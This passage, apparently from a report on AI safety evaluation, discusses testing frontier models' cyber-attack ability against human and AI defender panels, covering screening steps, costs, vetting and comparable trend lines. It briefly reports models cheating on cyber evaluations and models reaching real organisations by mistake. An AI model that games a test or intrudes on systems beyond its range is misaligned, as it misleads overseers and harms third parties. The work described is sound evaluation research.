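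A developer might accept defenders whom it wouldn't accept as customers, because they would watch the model rather than use it. But they could still see sensitive information. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was still reporting to the software's maintainers when Fortune wrote about them. If a model did that during a defended trial, the analysts' logs could contain much of a working attack on software that real companies run. Vetting would then have to cover what the defenders do with the logs, and the defenders would have to keep the flaws secret until the maintainers had issued a fix.

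These limits affect the four pools unequally. An evaluator can clear its own analysts once and use them for every model, and it can clear contractors one by one. Military defenders may already hold security clearances, but a multinational exercise would expose an export-controlled model to dozens of governments. Student teams and volunteers would probably be the last to get permission, although they were among the cheapest.

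Earlier access to models would make panels easier to schedule. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently, outside tests often took place on the final version of a model, shortly before release. It argues for evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo Research is working towards that role, so it stands to benefit from the proposal. Such an evaluator could learn early that a strong model was in development and book a panel weeks ahead. However, the panel would face an unfinished model, and the final version may be better, as with the two versions of Mythos Preview.

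### Choosing which models face people

Because of these limits, an evaluator can't test every model against a panel, so it makes sense to run cheap trials before expensive ones.

1. Every model attacks the undefended range ten times. A model that never gets through goes no further.
2. Each model that gets through attacks the same range ten times with AI agents defending it.
3. Each model that still succeeds faces a human panel.

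Suppose 20 models appear in a year, eight get through the undefended range and three of those also beat the AI defenders. At the prices in the table, testing all 20 on the undefended range costs $33,600, testing the eight against AI defenders costs $26,900, and testing the three against human defenders costs $187,200 if the evaluator uses its own analysts. The total is about $248,000, whereas testing all 20 against human defenders would cost $1.25 million.

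The first step also catches mistakes. Zero Energy had a router error that the reviewers missed, and AISI's July evaluation had faulty prompts. After a repair, repeating ten undefended runs costs $1,680, while repeating ten defended runs costs about $58,000, excluding training. The evaluator may also need new defenders, because the original panel already knows the network.

Testers who drop a model after the first step assume that defenders never make an attack easier, which is nearly always true. A careless panel could leave an administrator's password in a shared file or open a port for its own tools, but this is unlikely to be enough for a model that couldn't get in at all to succeed.

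However, ten failures don't rule out that a model can succeed. A model that succeeds one time in ten on average will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. A model may also fail because it had too little time. AISI found that raising the cap on computing changes the measured capability, so a model that fails at one budget may pass at a larger one. Successes also need checking, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Without a check, testers would convene a panel for a model that reached the goal only by exploiting a fault in the test.

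The second step is weaker. Alias Robotics claims that its automated defender cut attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%. But a model that an AI defender stops every time might still get past a person at the end of a night shift, and nobody has compared the two kinds of defender on these test ranges. The evaluator would be wise to send a random sample of the models that fail the second step to the human panel anyway. If people stop those as well, the evaluator can rely on the second step with more confidence.

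This summer, Anthropic's models reached real organisations by mistake, and two of those that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed until they were told. Two cases are only weak evidence that people can miss intrusions, but a defence that stops a model on the test range may not resemble what those organisations had.

The sequence of tests also has to fit within the access period. With four days, the evaluator could run the first step in parallel on the first day and the second step on the next, if the runs took no longer than the median. That would leave about two days for trials with people, enough for one paused trial of median length. The panel would have to be on standby before anyone knew whether the model would get that far. Most trials with people would therefore probably happen after release. Their results could still help companies defend themselves, and perhaps inform the developer's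 next model, but would come too late to affect the decision to release this one.

### Weak models and the trend line

As early as October 2024, AISI said it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art. This is the right choice for finding the greatest danger, and screening makes the selection more precise, but the resulting record covers only the strongest models.

If a panel stopped next year's best model in five trials out of ten, nobody could tell whether that was better or worse than before, because this year's models were either never tested against a panel or tested against a different one. Results from undefended tests couldn't supply the missing comparison, as AISI has warned, and two models have already succeeded in every completed run on the hardest range.

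An evaluator can make results from different panels comparable by having every new panel face the same older model. In the example, five of these trials for each of the three panels would cost $29,000 a panel, and the budget would then cover two new models instead of three. The trials would also give each panel some practice on the range and let the evaluator check whether this year's panel is stronger than last year's. The time limit and token budget would have to stay the same from year to year, or the trend would partly reflect any increase in them.

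The reference model has to remain available, but a company can withdraw its own models at any time. An open-weight model avoids this problem because anyone can download and keep its files. AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Because an open model is already public, an evaluator could also show it to students, volunteers or soldiers from 29 countries without asking a developer to approve each person, but would still need the safety monitoring.

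A reference model must be able to complete the undefended range, or the panel has nothing to stop. No open model is known to have completed Zero Energy. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh of the NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach this level in 2027. Until then, evaluators could start a trend line on an easier range such as The Last Ones.
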